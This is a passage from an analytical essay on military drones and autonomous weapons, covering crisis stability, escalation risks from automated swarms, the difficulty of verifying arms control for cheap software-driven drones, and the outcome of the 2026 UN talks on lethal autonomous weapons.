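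The Israeli attack is more relevant to crisis stability because it was part of a first strike, whereas Ukraine and Russia had been at war for years. Neither attack relied much on fast iteration. Ukraine's president said his country's operation took more than 18 months to prepare, and most of that effort presumably went into secrecy and transport.

Hidden drones threaten a few expensive, exposed weapons far more than they threaten many cheap, scattered ones. If an army spreads its own drones across hundreds of trucks and sheds, an enemy can destroy little on the first day and is less tempted to strike. The danger is greatest when one side has hidden drones and the other has bombers parked in the open, especially if those bombers also carry nuclear weapons. Sheltering the bombers would reduce the risk without any agreement between the two sides.

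Long-range drones that have to fly the whole distance are less suited to surprise. A propeller-driven Shahed takes about five and a half hours to fly 1,000 km, while a ballistic missile takes less than 15 minutes. The drone's slower flight gives the defender time to find out what is happening, provided its radar detects the drones and its leaders are not afraid of what they might be carrying.

Automation could take that time away. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue that two swarms monitoring each other at close range would be under pressure to fire within seconds, because the one that waited might be destroyed. A malfunction, or a glint of sunlight that the software mistook for a missile launch, could set off an exchange of fire before anyone understood the cause. They compare this to stock-market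 crashes in which trading programs react to each other.

Figures from the Cold War suggest how reliable an automatic response would have to be. Kempkey and colleagues report that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, and somebody had to assess each one. If software had had a one-in-a-thousand chance of treating each alarm as real, the chance of at least one mistake in those years would have been about two in three.

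Michael Horowitz takes a more mixed view in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He agrees that fighting at machine speed could make a country fear losing quickly unless it strikes first. He also stresses how little each country knows about what its rivals' autonomous systems can do, because their abilities lie mostly in software. But he argues that commanders have their own reasons to avoid a weapon they can't predict or control, which should slow its adoption for the most dangerous tasks.

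In late 2026, people still chose the targets for most drones, and the swarms that Altmann and Sauer describe were mostly hypothetical. Automated air defences, however, have existed for decades and have killed people by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing all three crew members. Nobody retaliated, because the victims were on the same side, but a similar mistake between rivals during a crisis could have led to retaliation.

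When designs change quickly, each side is less certain about the other's latest variant. Showing off a new variant helps a rival prepare a response, so a country has a reason to keep it secret. But a secret weapon can't deter a rival, which may then start a war it would otherwise have avoided. A government with a temporary lead may also feel pressure to use it now. The timing model suggests that this pressure is usually weak, since a side that expects to be ahead again in a month loses little by waiting. The pressure would be stronger if a brief advantage could bring a lasting gain, such as the capture of an island.

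### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Drones may also make crises less dangerous, because nobody dies when one is shot down. In June 2019 Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that costs more than $100 million. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter damaged an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water, and the United States did not retaliate militarily. When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO aircraft shot some down and the allies held consultations.

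Experiments support this interpretation. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals playing through crises responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. They were also more willing to send drones on risky missions, so the total risk could still rise. If each incident were a fifth as likely to escalate but there were ten times as many incidents, the overall risk of escalation would double.

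In the reassuring cases, drones were attacked or entered another country's airspace. When a drone kills people, governments respond much as they would to any other weapon. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons includes concerns that these weapons could lower the threshold for conflict and escalate conflicts.

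### Why fast change makes arms control harder

Classic arms control limited large weapons that took years to build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size of battleships, which nobody could hide. Navies still moved part of their competition to cruisers, which the treaty limited less strictly. A drone maker can redesign its product far more quickly than a shipyard could.

Limits on designs go out of date when the important features change. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an export arrangement that began in 1987, is strictest about weapons that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The governments that set these thresholds were thinking of missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead. A Shahed flies up to 2,000 km but carries about a tenth of that payload, so it falls outside the strictest category. Negotiators could lower the payload limit, but they would then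 restrict many civilian drones too.

Software would be even harder to inspect. Drones with and without terminal guidance look much alike, and an engineer can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous by loading a new program, provided it has a suitable camera and computer. The code could change the day after an inspection. Countries would also resist showing their code to a rival, which could use it to learn how to defeat the drone. In a stag hunt, this secrecy could prevent an agreement even if both sides preferred one.

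Weapons are hard to count when many small factories make them. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 18 inspections a year before it expired in February 2026. At that rate, inspectors would need almost 28 years to visit each of Ukraine's 500 or so FPV drone makers once. Many of these companies work with commercial parts in ordinary buildings, so inspectors might not know where to go. The few large plants that make long-range drones and jet engines would be easier to find and watch.

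### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on what an agreement might contain. The group's mandate required it to adopt its report by consensus, so any member state could block the report (United Nations, 2025).

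The experts adopted a report on 4 September 2026, and their chair presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting (automatic transcript under United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the existing laws of war apply. It also calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide how humans should control these weapons.

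Support for a treaty was growing by then. By September, Human Rights Watch (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. During the November review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots raised its count to 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure appears to include states that were only open to the idea, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

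The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an international instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became a proposal for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 in the morning both were removed. Løvold writes for an outlet published by the advocacy group Lex International, but Jurist also reports that Russian and American opposition prevented a treaty mandate.

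The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a text and a deadline, but the countries that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant states include those that have the technology, so a treaty concluded elsewhere without them would leave out some of the countries it most needs to cover.

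The drafts from the talks define autonomous weapons by what they do, which avoids one of the problems with limiting designs. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. That definition would cover a plywood drone or a cruise missile, and it would not become obsolete when a weapon got a new engine or camera. In August 2026, the ICRC urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition in the experts' draft report.

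Rules about use would also still apply when designs change. A working paper, ICRC (2026), proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, and not civilian objects that an army is using. The Russian drone that reportedly selected propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as its target would have broken the second rule, even if soldiers had been refuelling there.

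Others could check compliance with such rules after an attack without inspecting a factory, as Ukrainian specialists did when they read the code from one of the Zaporizhzhia drones. This method depends on finding readable wreckage, and the accused country can dispute the findings. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more systematic check in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Each country would keep a sealed record of the human decision behind every attack and publish a short code computed from that record. If someone later questioned the attack, the country would open the record, and inspectors could use the published code to confirm that nobody had altered the record. The country could keep its targeting software secret, but a government that had broken the rules might refuse to cooperate.

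| Proposal | Survives a new design? | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on range or payload | Often not | Examine or test the weapon |
| Limits on numbers | Yes, if the definition is broad | Count weapons and visit factories, which is impractical for small drones |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Yes | Wreckage, code and sealed records |
| Attacks only on military objectives by nature | Yes | The same, and what the weapon hit |
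| Rules for encounters between rival forces | Yes | Watch how the weapons behave |

The last proposal in the table has a precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which told warships how to behave near each other without limiting their number or design. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). It could, for example, set distances that drones must keep from another country's ships. Rivals could agree on that without trusting each other much, since each could see whether the other's drones kept their distance. Such an agreement would do more for crisis stability than for arms-race stability because, like the ICRC's rules, it would not limit how many drones a country builds.
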